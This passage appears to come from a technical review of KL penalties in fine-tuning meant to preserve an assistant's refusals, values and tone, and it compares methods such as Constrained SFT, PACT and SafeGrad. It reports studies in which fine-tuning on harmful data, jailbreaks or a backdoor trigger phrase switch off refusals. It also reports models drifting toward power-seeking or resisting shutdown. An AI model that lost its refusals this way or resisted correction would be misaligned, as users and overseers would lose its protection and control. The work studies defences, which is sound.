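| Rising throughout | 0.5 | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| First pass only | 0.33 | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Last pass only | 0.33 | 39.1 | 42.0 |

Among schedules with the same average weight, applying the penalty in the first pass left GSM8K accuracy 14 points higher than applying it in the last pass, and lowering the weight over training beat raising it by 12 points.

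The comparison of French answers is less clear because the percentages are averages over all of training. The figure for applying the penalty only in the last pass includes two passes without a penalty, so it does not show how often the finished model answered in French.

A decaying schedule is risky because the model spends the end of training with little or no penalty. In the experiment on bad medical advice in the previous section, broad misalignment returned when training continued without the penalty. French answers did not return in this way, averaging 7.3% when the penalty applied only to the first of three passes. But Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably induce misalignment with their data, so their results do not show that a decaying penalty would prevent it.

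### Aiming at a fixed KL

Ziegler and colleagues found that reinforcement learning runs with the same $\lambda$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted $\lambda$ during training to reach it:

$$e_t=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

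The clip function limits the relative error to 20% in either direction, so $\lambda$ changes by at most 2% per update. One experiment used a target KL of 8 for 24-token continuations. With that target, a measured KL of 8.4 raises $\lambda$ by 0.5%, and anything above 9.6 raises it by the full 2%. At that rate, $\lambda$ doubles in 35 updates.

A developer could use the same rule in SFT by measuring the KL on the penalty text. But the KL is zero at the start, so the controller would keep lowering $\lambda$ until the KL approached the target. If this took 100 updates, $\lambda$ could fall to 13% of its initial value. This would weaken the penalty early in training, when Yanagisawa and colleagues found it most useful. Keeping $\lambda$ constant until the KL first reaches the target would avoid this, although none of the SFT sweeps above tested a controller.

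Two runs with the same KL can differ in what they preserve. Yuan and colleagues argue that the difference depends on the direction in which the weights move. In their experiments on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, full fine-tuning often improved performance on the target task but weakened reasoning and general skills. Training only selected layers could improve performance on the task while preserving both. A run that meets its KL target therefore still needs tests of the assistant's character.

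### A selection procedure

These results suggest the following way to choose $\lambda$.

1. Fix the KL direction, the averaging, the penalty text, the learning rate and the number of passes before the sweep. Changing any of them later means repeating it.

2. Train once with $\lambda = 0$ and then on a logarithmic grid, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Extend the grid upwards if the largest weight still lets the character drift, and downwards if the smallest already harms the task. Then add values where the character scores change fastest. For the Medical dataset these would lie between 0.03 and 0.1.

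3. Score the task and the character separately, on held-out prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the penalty text. Count incoherent answers separately too, since they can hide a change in either score. Rare failures need many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 independent answers from each model.

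4. Decide in advance how much drift is acceptable, and take the smallest $\lambda$ that stays within the limit. With a limit of 2% general misalignment, the Kaczér sweep would give 0.01 for Code and 0.1 for Medical. Security just misses the limit at 0.1, with 2.04%, and the next weight costs almost half of the remaining task learning. In such a case the developer should repeat the run with other random seeds and try values in between.

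5. Report the measured KL beside $\lambda$, with its direction, the text used and whether it is per token or per answer. Measure it on the task data, where it closely predicted forgetting in the experiment that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, and on a fixed set of general prompts. A developer with a different codebase can then adjust $\lambda$ until the KL matches.

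## Refusals, and penalties on selected tokens

Averaging the KL penalty uniformly over an answer's tokens works badly for refusals, because the first few tokens largely determine whether the answer is a refusal. Answers that open with "I can't" almost always refuse, and those that open with "Sure" usually comply. In the example from the first section, fine-tuning lowers the probability of the refusal opening "I" from 0.9 to 0.5. Even if no later prediction changes, the share of answers that comply rises from 10% to 50%. The forward KL at that position is 0.37, which adds only 0.0012 to the average over a 300-token answer. A slight change in wording that produces a KL of 0.01 at every position raises the average eight times as much, but may not change any refusals.

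Averaging over tokens dilutes the cross-entropy as much as the KL penalty, so it doesn't change their relative strength at the opening token. But the model uses the same weights at every position, and the hundreds of later tokens dominate both gradients. A weight change that reduces the loss on those tokens can also alter the opening, and a developer who watches only the average KL will probably miss it.

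In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) worked with the chat versions of Gemma and Llama-2. They argued that an assistant's refusals would be harder to undo if fine-tuning protected its predictions for the first few tokens of a response. The token-level methods below all build on this idea or use the paper's training objective as a baseline.

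How much refusals depend on the opening tokens varies with how the developer trained them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers at each position. Averaged over three models, the suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 after standard direct preference optimisation and 9.0 after a staged version. For an assistant trained with the staged version, a penalty on only the first few tokens would leave much of the learned resistance unprotected.

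### A limit that is tightest at the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues replace the cross-entropy with a loss that already contains the original assistant:

$$L=-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_0(y_t)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The number $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the loss restricts change at position $t$, and is not a penalty weight. It is larger for the first few tokens than for the rest. Later papers call the method Constrained SFT.

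The gradient shows what the loss does. It equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient at each position multiplied by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}},\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_0(y_t)}.$$

At the start of training $\rho_t$ is 1, so $w_t$ is 1 and the update is the same as in plain SFT. With $\beta_t=2$, the push toward the dataset's token falls to 40% of normal once the token's probability has doubled, and to 2% once it has risen tenfold. With $\beta_t=0.1$, a tenfold rise only reduces the push to 89%. The opening of the answer therefore soon stops changing much, while the rest trains almost normally.

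This loss differs from a KL term in two ways. First, its multiplier is never negative, so it slows the rise in the probability of the dataset's token but never lowers it, and there is no point at which the dataset and the original assistant balance. Second, it depends only on the dataset's token, like the single-token estimate that Du and colleagues used.

Results for Constrained SFT vary widely. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five small chat models for 20 epochs on 300 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, the set used in the GPT-3.5 experiment in the first section, with complying answers. Plain SFT raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers) to about 97% on HEx-PHI, while Constrained SFT held it between 4% and 14%. But in the experiments on PACT described below, where a tenth of the data was harmful, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with Constrained SFT answered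 45.5% to 80% of the requests in HarmBench, another test set. The two groups used different learning rates, numbers of steps and judges. Goel and colleagues also found that Constrained SFT protects much less at higher learning rates, which is consistent with a loss that can slow a change but not reverse it.

### Does early KL predict lost refusals?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *LookAhead Tuning* that the change in a model's safety correlates negatively with $D^{(m)}$, the reverse KL from the original assistant over the first $m$ answer tokens.

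Their method changes the training data rather than adding a KL term. It makes the opening tokens easy to predict, so they produce little gradient. One version puts the first six tokens of the correct answer into the prompt. The other adds "Let's solve this problem." to the start of the answer and tells the model in the prompt that the answer begins with that sentence. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data, either GSM8K or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to HEx-PHI, first to the plain requests and then under a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the refusals.

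| Training | GSM8K: plain | GSM8K: jailbreak | SAMSum: plain | SAMSum: jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 99.39 | 90.30 | 99.39 | 90.30 |
| Plain SFT | 96.67 | 46.97 | 69.09 | 30.61 |
| Constrained SFT | 98.79 | 50.30 | 69.70 | 36.06 |
| Correct opening in the prompt | 98.48 | 60.61 | 94.85 | 49.39 |
| Fixed opening sentence | 99.39 | 62.42 | 96.67 | 56.67 |

Liu and colleagues then measured the KL at each answer position on harmful prompts. Their models were safer than the baselines and had clearly lower KL over the first four tokens, but about the same KL over tokens five to eight. That pattern fits the claim and is more informative than a comparison of average KL. But the evidence comes from a handful of fine-tuned versions of one model from 2023, and changing the data may have protected refusals in other ways. We also can't tell from the correlation how much a given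 reduction in early KL would improve safety. Constrained SFT, which limits early change on the task answers, hardly helped on SAMSum. It also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 42.9% to 35.6%, while accuracy with the fixed sentence was 40.8%.

### Penalising safety-related tokens

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method that selects entries in the vocabulary instead of positions in the answer. It penalises changes in the probabilities of about fifty tokens that distinguish a safe assistant from the model it came from.

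To find these tokens, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions, and ran both this model and its base model (the version before assistant training) over the answers. At every position they subtracted the base model's probability for each vocabulary token from the assistant's, and they averaged the differences to give each token $v$ a score $d(v)$. The ten highest-scoring tokens were *I*, *'m*, the comma, *or*, *Such*, *provide*, *can*, *cannot*, *but* and *assistant*. Other models need their own lists, though *I* appears in the top ten for all four models they tested.

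Adding 5 to the logits of the top fifty tokens cut the base model's attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens gave a rate of 35%. Banning the fifty tokens raised the rate to only 41.5%, so the base model could still avoid most harmful answers without them. The first result may also overstate the tokens' importance, because a model pushed toward "I cannot" at every step would presumably refuse harmless questions too.

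The penalty is a forward KL restricted to the set $S$ of safety tokens. Its target multiplies the original assistant's probabilities by the scores and rescales them:

$$\tilde p_0(v)=\frac{p_0(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{u\in S}p_0(u)\,d(u)}.$$

The penalty weights the original assistant's probabilities by the scores but leaves the fine-tuned model's unweighted, so it is not smallest when the two models match. Suppose two safety tokens are equally likely under the original but have scores of 0.2 and 0.05. The target gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the penalty starts at 0.19 instead of zero. Training then pushes the first token's probability above its value in the original.

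Once the answer in a harmful training example has begun to comply, the original assistant also tends to predict more compliance, so matching its predictions there does little to preserve refusals. Wang and colleagues therefore run the original a second time without the user's prompt and mix the two sets of logits. The second set's share depends on how widely the fine-tuned model spreads its probability over the safety tokens, compared with the run without the prompt. Their formula keeps this share between about 0.27 and 0.73 at the early positions, so both runs contribute to the target there. After a set number of tokens, the share fades to zero.

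The main experiments used a penalty weight of 3 and a training set of 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. The tasks were GSM8K, SST-2 (judging whether film reviews are positive) and AGNEWS (sorting news by topic). The table gives task accuracy and the attack success rate on HarmBench for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both in percent.

| Training | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: attacks | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: attacks | AGNEWS: accuracy | AGNEWS: attacks |
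|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 56.56 | 7.00 | 87.16 | 7.00 | 83.20 | 7.00 |
| Plain SFT | 81.65 | 94.50 | 95.87 | 95.00 | 89.90 | 95.00 |
| Constrained SFT | 55.95 | 80.00 | 92.32 | 45.50 | 89.30 | 45.50 |
| PACT | 80.89 | 29.50 | 92.78 | 20.50 | 89.10 | 13.50 |

On StrongREJECT, an easier test for these models, PACT's attack success rates were 9.3%, 6.4% and 5.8% for the three tasks, compared with 71% to 93% for plain SFT and 1.6% for the original model. PACT kept nearly all of the accuracy gain on GSM8K but lost about a third of it on SST-2. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, it reduced the HarmBench attack success rate to 0%, below the original model's 9.5%. A target that exaggerates refusal tokens could produce this result.

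The same paper added the parts one at a time on AGNEWS, which shows how much the KL term does by itself.

| Penalty | Accuracy | StrongREJECT attacks | HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SFT) | 89.90 | 83.71 | 95.00 |
| KL over the full vocabulary | 89.30 | 36.74 | 73.00 |
| Only safety tokens | 88.50 | 25.88 | 69.00 |
| Scores added to the target | 89.20 | 18.85 | 51.50 |
| Target mixed with the run without the prompt | 88.70 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
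| Mixing fades after the opening | 89.10 | 5.75 | 13.50 |

An ordinary KL penalty accounts for 60% of the total reduction in attack success on StrongREJECT but only 27% on HarmBench. Restricting the penalty to safety tokens, the idea in the paper's title, lowers attack success on HarmBench by just four points. The largest reduction on HarmBench, 41 points, comes from changing the original assistant's input. The components might rank differently if they were added in another order. The table also has only one row for the full-vocabulary KL, so it does not show what that penalty could do with a better-tuned $\lambda$.

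In a further test, each harmful training answer began with a fixed refusal sentence, followed by the harmful content. Plain SFT on this data gave a 95% attack success rate on HarmBench, and PACT gave 5.5%. PACT takes 1.6 times as long as plain SFT and uses 1.8 times as much memory.

### A penalty weight set by a critic

A dataset may contain both harmless and harmful examples, and a strong penalty is useful mainly on the harmful ones. Goel and colleagues adjust the weight during training according to a harm score $s$ between 0 and 1, supplied by a separate model that they call a safety critic. Their loss is

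$$L=(1-b)\,L_{\text{SFT}}+b\,D,\qquad b=0.1+0.8\,s.$$

Dividing by $1-b$ turns this into the usual form with $\lambda=b/(1-b)$. An example gets $\lambda\approx0.11$ if the critic scores it as harmless and $\lambda=9$ if the critic scores it as fully harmful. The paper writes the penalty as reverse KL, but the formula for its implementation is forward KL. If the original assistant gave a complying opening a probability of 0.01, the one-position optimum for forward KL raises that to 0.90 for an example scored as harmless and 0.11 for one scored as fully harmful.

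One of the two critics is a logistic regression on the original model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. The other is a language model, gpt-oss-20b, which rates generated answers from 1 to 5. Both rank answers much as human raters do (rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.99), and they gave nearly equal results in training.

After training on the 300 harmful examples, the critic-weighted penalty held the attack success rate between 1.7% and 9.1%, slightly better than Constrained SFT for most models. A fixed weight of $b=0.9$ did about as well, with rates of 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% with the critic. With a fixed weight of $b=0.1$, the rate exceeded 89%. When every example is harmful, the protection comes from a strong KL penalty, and the critic adds little because its score should always be high.

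The critic should be useful on mixed data, where it can leave the harmless examples almost unpenalized. Goel and colleagues mixed 1% to 9% harmful examples into Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions from the first section. Plain SFT gave attack success rates of 63% to 95%, Constrained SFT 3% to 12% and the critic-weighted penalty 1% to 9%. Answers to ordinary instructions were close in quality to those from plain SFT, usually a few points lower. They tested fixed weights only on the wholly harmful data, so the mixed experiment does not show how much better the critic is than a well-chosen constant. They also prove that an adaptive weight can never do worse than a fixed one, but the proof assumes that the controller picks the best weight for every example, which makes the result true almost by definition.

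The critic helped more against a backdoor, a trigger phrase that switches off refusals. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, except when the phrase was present. After plain SFT, four of the five models complied with at least 90% of requests containing the phrase. Constrained SFT reduced this to between 21% and 46%, and the critic-weighted penalty reduced it to between 4% and 18%.

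The balance can also change within an answer. Goel and colleagues describe Dynamic Safety Shaping, a 2025 method by Peng and colleagues in which a guard model scores the answer at successive points. The loss uses cross-entropy on the safe parts and shifts toward a KL penalty on the unsafe ones. This requires querying the guard model repeatedly.

### KL on safety prompts, with conflicting gradients removed

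The methods described so far compute their penalties on the task data. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead measures forward KL on 100 harmful prompts with safe answers, and also changes how the KL term combines with the task loss.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss and $h$ that of the KL. If $g\cdot h$ is negative, a step that improves the task increases the KL, and the method removes the opposing part of $g$:

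$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h.$$

The update uses $g'+\lambda h$. When $g\cdot h$ is zero or positive, $g$ stays as it is.

The projection matters because the KL gradient $h$ is tiny while the model is close to the original. Suppose $h$ has length 0.01 and the task gradient has a component of −1 along its direction. With $\lambda=1$, an ordinary sum leaves −0.99, so training keeps weakening the refusals. The projection removes the −1 and leaves +0.01. The projection's effect depends on the direction of $h$, not its length, which probably explains why the results hardly depend on $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the share of unsafe replies only from 4.4% to 3.4%, and task accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%.

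Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 SST-2 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. Averaged over these proportions, 49.4% of replies to harmful prompts were unsafe after plain SFT and 4.0% after SafeGrad. Task accuracy was 94.3% with plain SFT and 93.7% with SafeGrad. When the safety examples were mixed into the training data instead, 3.1% of replies were unsafe at the lowest proportion and 37.5% at the highest, whereas the share stayed below 4.5% with SafeGrad at every proportion. SafeGrad's average was 2.9% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

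To see what the KL penalty contributes, they replaced it with cross-entropy on the safe answers and kept the projection. With a fifth of the data harmful, unsafe replies rose from 4.4% to 11.7%, while the use of GPU memory and time fell by almost half. The gap was far larger with only ten safety examples, when unsafe replies were 4.6% with the KL penalty and 31.5% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy needed at least 100 examples to come close. This agrees with what Azarbal and colleagues found earlier, that a small protective dataset helps more when used for a KL penalty than when added to the training data.

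The effect of the projection is harder to isolate. At the same harmful proportion, mixing in the safety examples gave 32.7% unsafe replies, compared with 11.7% for cross-entropy with projection. But SafeGrad also draws a full batch of safety examples at every step, which gives them more weight than mixing does. Isolating the projection would require a run with the same KL on the same prompts but no projection, and that run is missing.

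Wang and colleagues compared SafeGrad with PACT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using AGNEWS with 10% harmful data. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 87.2% for SafeGrad and 87.8% for PACT. SafeGrad did slightly better on StrongREJECT (1.3% against PACT's 2.6%), and PACT did better on HarmBench (1% against SafeGrad's 9%). The original assistant scored 9.5% on HarmBench, so SafeGrad brought the model back to about its original level, as one would expect from a penalty that is lowest when the model matches the original assistant.

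### Harmless task data

Harmful examples directly train a model not to refuse, while harmless ones weaken refusals only as a side effect, by an amount that depends on the dataset. When Wang and colleagues trained on AGNEWS alone, the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose only from 7% to 8%. When 5% of the data was harmful, it rose to 93%. Without harmful data, PACT therefore had little room to improve on plain SFT. Its attack success rate was 6%, and its accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 90.9% for plain SFT.

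Other harmless datasets do more damage, as SAMSum did to Llama-2. Goel and colleagues trained their five models on GSM8K with no harmful examples and measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI. (The next section takes up the refusal scores of Elcock and colleagues after training on math and code.)

| Model | Original assistant | Plain SFT | Constrained SFT | Critic-weighted KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
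| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.35 | 29.00 | 22.33 | 19.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 12.33 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.00 | 10.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.05 | 14.33 | 12.67 | 11.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.72 | 14.00 | 20.00 | 13.33 |

The critic-weighted penalty recovered most of the loss in the two Llama models but little in the two Qwen models, and Phi stayed far above its original rate. After training on harmful data, the same method had brought Phi's rate down to 1.7%. The difference may be because a math problem should get a low harm score, which keeps $\lambda$ near 0.11, its weakest value, even though the refusals are still eroding.

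SafeGrad's projection is similarly limited when the training data is harmless. Yi and colleagues found that the cosine between the task and safety gradients was 0.02 on harmless data and fell steadily to −0.16 as the share of harmful data rose to 100%. With harmless data, the projection would on average have little to remove, so SafeGrad would rely mostly on its KL penalty on safety prompts. That penalty does not depend on detecting harm in the training data, so it should still help, but their results start at 5% harmful data and do not test this.

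### Refusing too much

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on all the safety tests above. The evaluations of PACT, SafeGrad and the critic-weighted penalty do not measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, especially ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. High accuracy on SST-2 or GSM8K rules out a model that refuses everything, and Goel and colleagues' Alpaca scores make widespread refusal of ordinary instructions unlikely. However, these benchmarks do not cover the borderline requests where over-refusal usually occurs.

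The risk probably differs between the designs. A plain KL penalty discourages both new and lost refusals on its penalty text, because both are departures from the original assistant. PACT's target favours refusal tokens more than the original assistant did, and on some tests PACT produced a model that complied less often than the original. A developer who uses PACT should compare the two models on harmless requests with alarming wording before treating a lower attack success rate as an improvement.

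## Values, stances and tone

An assistant can keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning while its other habits change. It may agree more often with users who are wrong, or become more willing to resist being shut down. Elcock and colleagues ran the broadest test of how the KL penalty affects such habits, covering the fifteen traits introduced in the first section. They fine-tuned all the weights of small chat models on either MATH (mathematics problems with worked solutions) for three passes or TACO (programming problems with code) for ten.

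Four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained with plain SFT. The two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, were also trained with the penalty. The penalty was reverse KL over the full vocabulary, measured on the task text, with $\lambda$ set to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5.

### The fifteen traits

| Domain | Traits | What the score is based on |
|---|---|---|
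| Safety | Refusal, resistance to jailbreaks | Written replies to harmful requests |
| Factuality | Truthfulness, hallucination | Written answers, and multiple choice for truthfulness |
| Stance stability | Belief consistency, sycophancy | Written answers to reworded questions; A/B choices for sycophancy |
| Social harm | Toxicity, bias | Probabilities of given answers or sentences |
| Controllability | Corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, coordination with other AI systems | A/B choices |
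| Instructability | Instruction following | Written answers checked against explicit constraints |

In an A/B choice, the tester gives the model a question with two answers and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them, without having it write a reply. Nine of the fifteen traits are measured only this way, including sycophancy, power-seeking and corrigibility, which here means accepting correction, modification or shutdown by the people in charge. A model may pick the cooperative answer about shutdown and still argue against shutdown in a conversation. The toxicity score is the model's accuracy at telling toxic statements from benign ones, so it does not show whether the model writes abuse.

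Elcock and colleagues count a score as equivalent to the original's only if the data rule out, at the 5% significance level, a change of more than five percentage points in either direction. This is sensible because a small test can easily miss a change, so failing to detect one does not show that nothing changed. They classify the remaining scores as shifted if the change is clear and indeterminate otherwise.

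### The effect of the penalty

For the sweep over $\lambda$ they scored subtests separately. Two models and two tasks gave 112 scores at each weight.

| λ | Mean absolute change (points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

A KL weight of 0.05 did very little. A weight of 0.1 reduced the average change by 19%, and 0.5 reduced it by half. The penalty had a much stronger effect on emergent misalignment, where a weight of 0.1 removed around 90% of the misaligned answers. One possible reason is that the KL grows faster than the shift in probabilities, so a broad drift made of many small shifts adds little to the penalty. The two experiments also differ in their data and in how much of the model they trained.

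Worked solutions and code contain no questions about shutdown or contested opinions, so the halving at $\lambda = 0.5$ shows that a penalty on task text can protect unrelated traits through the shared weights. The penalty could do this just by keeping the whole model close to the original, so the next section compares the drift with task learning.

Nearly half the scores were indeterminate at every weight, probably in many cases because the tests were too small. Most of the A/B subtests have about 500 questions. If the original and fine-tuned models both score near 50%, treating their answers as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points for the difference. A subtest of that size could not establish equivalence within five points even if the two scores were identical.

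The sweep also seems to have used the two models that drifted less. Plain SFT changed the subtest scores by an average of 8.76 points across all four models, but by 4.68 points for the two in the sweep. If both figures cover the same subtests, the other two models, on which nobody tried the penalty, must have averaged at least 12.8 points.

Each combination of model, task and method is a single training run. The confidence intervals reflect the limited number of test questions, but not how much the result would change with another random seed.

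### Which traits move

Elcock and colleagues combined the subtests into traits and averaged the scores over the two tasks. Plain SFT changed the four models' scores by 4.96 points on average, with individual changes ranging from −26.00 to +18.44 points. Of the 60 scores (fifteen for each model), 18 had shifted and 32 were equivalent to the original model's. The largest changes were in controllability, which includes corrigibility and power-seeking, and in safety, which includes refusal. Factuality, which includes truthfulness, was also among the more affected domains.

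Sycophancy got worse early in training and then partly recovered, while instruction following kept falling. For Qwen2.5-3B trained on MATH, the instruction-following score was 7.39 points below the original model's at the first checkpoint and 11.83 points below at the last. Elcock and colleagues conclude that stopping early is unlikely to prevent the drift, because much of it can appear by the time the model has learned the task.

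As the penalty weight $\lambda$ increased, most of the affected scores moved back toward the original assistant's. Some traits did not return steadily, so a developer who cares about a particular trait has to test it at each weight.

### Measurements inside the model

In the same study, the researchers also checked whether the models' internal activations changed along with their answers. For each of seven traits, including refusal, sycophancy, corrigibility and power-seeking, they used pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour, such as a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic continuation. They averaged the activations over each side of the pairs and measured the distance between the two averages. The separation ratio is this distance divided by the same distance in the original model. A ratio below 1 means the model's activations distinguish the two behaviours less sharply than the original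 model's do.

Plain SFT lowered the ratio for several traits. Refusal and power-seeking were among those that changed clearly, while stereotyping and coordination stayed fairly stable. For Qwen2.5-3B trained on MATH with the penalty, the refusal ratio was 0.87 at $\lambda = 0.05$ and 0.92 at higher weights. This result covers one trait in one model on one task, and the ratio is not a refusal rate.

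Across checkpoints and models, changes in the distances correlated with changes in the test scores at 0.81 for refusal, 0.65 for corrigibility, −0.78 for sycophancy and −0.95 for power-seeking. Many of these checkpoints come from the same training runs and are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent checkpoints would.

The simpler reading of the negative signs is that a smaller separation goes with better scores on some traits and worse scores on others. Elcock and colleagues suggest instead that the measured direction may represent the absence of the behaviour, but the distance between two averages is the same whichever comes first, so swapping the two would not change the sign. The distances also kept moving further from the original assistant's while sycophancy was recovering. A developer could use the ratio as a warning that something has changed,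 but would still need behavioural tests to find out whether the change was for the worse.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Elcock and colleagues also trained all four models by reinforcement learning. A model wrote sixteen answers to each problem, and training favoured those that scored better on an automatic check. The trait scores changed by 1.53 points on average, compared with 4.96 under plain SFT. Of the 60 scores, 47 were equivalent to the original's and three had shifted, all of them in Llama-3.1-8B. That model resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it hallucinated much more.

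They conclude that SFT with the penalty still preserves alignment less well than reinforcement learning. This does not follow from the reported figures, because they are averaged differently. The 2.29 points at $\lambda = 0.5$ are an average over subtests in two models, while the 1.53 points are an average over whole traits in four. Combining subtests into traits lets opposite changes cancel, which for plain SFT reduced 8.76 points to 4.96. The same proportion would reduce 2.29 to about 1.3, below 1.53, though it may not hold for the penalised runs.

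The methods differed in training settings as well as in the source of the text. Reinforcement learning used a quarter of SFT's learning rate on MATH and half on TACO, and took fewer than half as many steps. It also had its own small KL penalty, measured on answers the model had written. A fair comparison would use the same models and scores, at settings where both methods had learned the task equally well.

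### Good and bad traits alike

After plain SFT, 28 of the 60 trait scores had moved in the direction Elcock and colleagues prefer, 30 had moved the other way and two had not changed. The KL penalty pulls scores that moved in either direction back toward the original assistant's, and they observed that it reduced some beneficial changes along with harmful ones.

If fine-tuning makes an assistant 8 points more truthful and 8 points more sycophantic, a penalty that halves both changes reduces the mean absolute drift from 8 points to 4. But the developer loses half of the improvement in truthfulness along with half of the increase in sycophancy. The sweep reports absolute changes, so it doesn't show whether the penalised models were better assistants overall than the plain ones.

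People may also disagree about which direction is better. Elcock and colleagues define corrigibility as accepting correction, yet they score a lower rate of accepting modification as better. Anyone who disagrees would have to reverse the sign before counting improvements, but the absolute changes would stay the same.

A developer who dislikes one of the original assistant's habits has to change it before making the frozen copy, or choose a penalty that lets the habit change. Liu and colleagues tested this second kind of penalty against hidden misalignment. They estimated how far the model had moved along a single trait and penalised it only when it left a narrow band around the original. This cut the share of misaligned answers by 78% with little loss in task performance. Other traits can still drift, and the developer must know in advance which trait to watch.

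### Persona questionnaires

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used questionnaires to test assistants for the "Dark Triad", three human personality traits: Machiavellianism (roughly, a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. The score is the probability that the model gives the answer a person with the trait would give. They fine-tuned several small chat models with LoRA adapters on GSM8K and on engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, for up to 800,000 tokens.

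For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K, plain SFT clearly raised the scores once training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. With a reverse KL penalty, the scores stayed statistically indistinguishable from the original model's at every length of training. Results were broadly similar for the other models and datasets, though training on legal questions caused less drift. Scores for toxicity, truthfulness, gender bias and emotional understanding were relatively stable under most methods, so there was little drift on these tests for the penalty to prevent.

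One reason for caution is that the penalty weight was only 0.001, a tenth of the smallest weight in the emergent-misalignment sweep. A weight that small should barely restrain the model, unless the code sums the KL over tokens while averaging the cross-entropy. Another is that the published formula subtracts the penalty from the loss, which as written would reward the model for moving away from the original. This is presumably a misprint.

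The refusal results from the same experiments are less favourable to the penalty. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it as limiting the growth in vulnerability to jailbreaks. But on GSM8K, averaged over all training lengths, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% with plain SFT. On the other three datasets, the penalised model did slightly better, by less than a percentage point. So a stable persona score doesn't mean that refusals are equally safe. A questionnaire about manipulation and self-regard also doesn't measure whether the assistant is still polite.

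### Tone

On prompts like those in the dataset, a moderate penalty will probably preserve little of the old tone. With forward KL and $\lambda = 0.1$, the original assistant contributes only 9% of the softened label at each position, and the dataset's answer contributes the rest. If the answers are terse, the model will mostly learn to be terse. A company that trains on its own support emails may want terse replies to support questions, but would be less happy to see them in every other conversation.

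Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, come closest to testing this kind of spread. They taught models a verbal tic, mentioning goblins. The choice follows an April 2026 OpenAI report that creature metaphors, rewarded in training for a nerdy persona, had turned up in conversations where they did not belong. The researchers generated the data by having Qwen3-4B answer ordinary user prompts with an instruction to always mention a goblin. They then fine-tuned two models on these answers, with "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt.

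Their penalty was forward KL with $\lambda = 1$, measured without a system prompt. For comparison, they tried adding the original model's answers, generated without a system prompt, to the training data. The table gives the percentage of answers to held-out prompts that mention a goblin.

| Model | Training | Under the training system prompt | Under other system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Plain SFT | 56.0 | 39.4 |
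| Qwen3-4B | With the KL penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | With the original's own answers added | 62.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain SFT | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With the KL penalty | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With the original's own answers added | 64.7 | 5.4 |

The penalty confined the tic almost entirely to the system prompt under which the model had learned it. The other system prompts included a noir detective, a secretary and an explicit ban on talking about goblins. The average across these other conditions slightly overstates how far the protection spread, because it includes the condition with no system prompt, where the penalty acts directly. Adding the original assistant's own answers to the training data worked equally well, as expected, since this method is closely related to forward KL.

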